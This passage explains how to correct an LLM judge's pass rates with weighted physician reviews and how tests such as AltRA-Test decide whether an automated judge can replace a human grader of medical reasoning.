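The two reviews can be combined into one estimate if each group counts in proportion to its size. The judge failed 19% of rationales, and physicians pass 21% of those. It passed 81%, and physicians pass 81.5% of those they sample:

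0.19 × 0.21 + 0.81 × 0.815 = 0.70

Simply pooling the 770 physician grades would give a pass rate of 37%, because the flagged rationales are heavily overrepresented. It is best to mix the two groups before physicians see them, so the physicians don't expect a flagged rationale to be bad.

### Tests for replacing a human grader

Correcting an average doesn't show whether an automated judge is good enough to take a physician's place on a grading panel. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this that needs at least three human graders and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining graders on each item. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half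 of the people.

That version requires the same people to grade the whole set, which busy physicians often can't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws items and three human grades for each, replaces one grade with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If physicians' agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and agreement may fall by at most 0.06, so the test must show that panels including the judge would agree at better than 0.34.

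Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about diagnostic reasoning. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard chain-of-thought prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended most on the task, so a pass on one kind of grading is weak evidence about another. About 100 items were often enough. On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

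The test means little when human graders barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2. Agreement among the experts who rated advice for women with rheumatic diseases, described earlier, was below that minimum.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reported a medical test of this type, which compared a jury with a single physician. The jury's kappa was 0.15 higher than the physician's (95% confidence interval, −0.01 to 0.29), so it passed, as did a cheaper jury of three models.

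Researchers can rule out some LLM judges before asking physicians to grade anything. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Their checks showed that some answers had been cut short and that one judge had flagged invented facts that no other judge flagged. Two of the cheaper, locally run judges scored much like the commercial ones on six of seven measures. But no dental hygiene expert has graded the answers, and DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and all be wrong.

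An automated judge that passes a replacement test still needs the correction. The test permits some loss of agreement, so a judge that is somewhat too lenient can pass, and its leniency would not average out over thousands of rationales. The same physician grades can be used for both the test and the correction if the rationales are a random sample. Having three physicians grade each of 100 rationales would take 300 grades, or about 37 hours at 7.4 minutes per grade.
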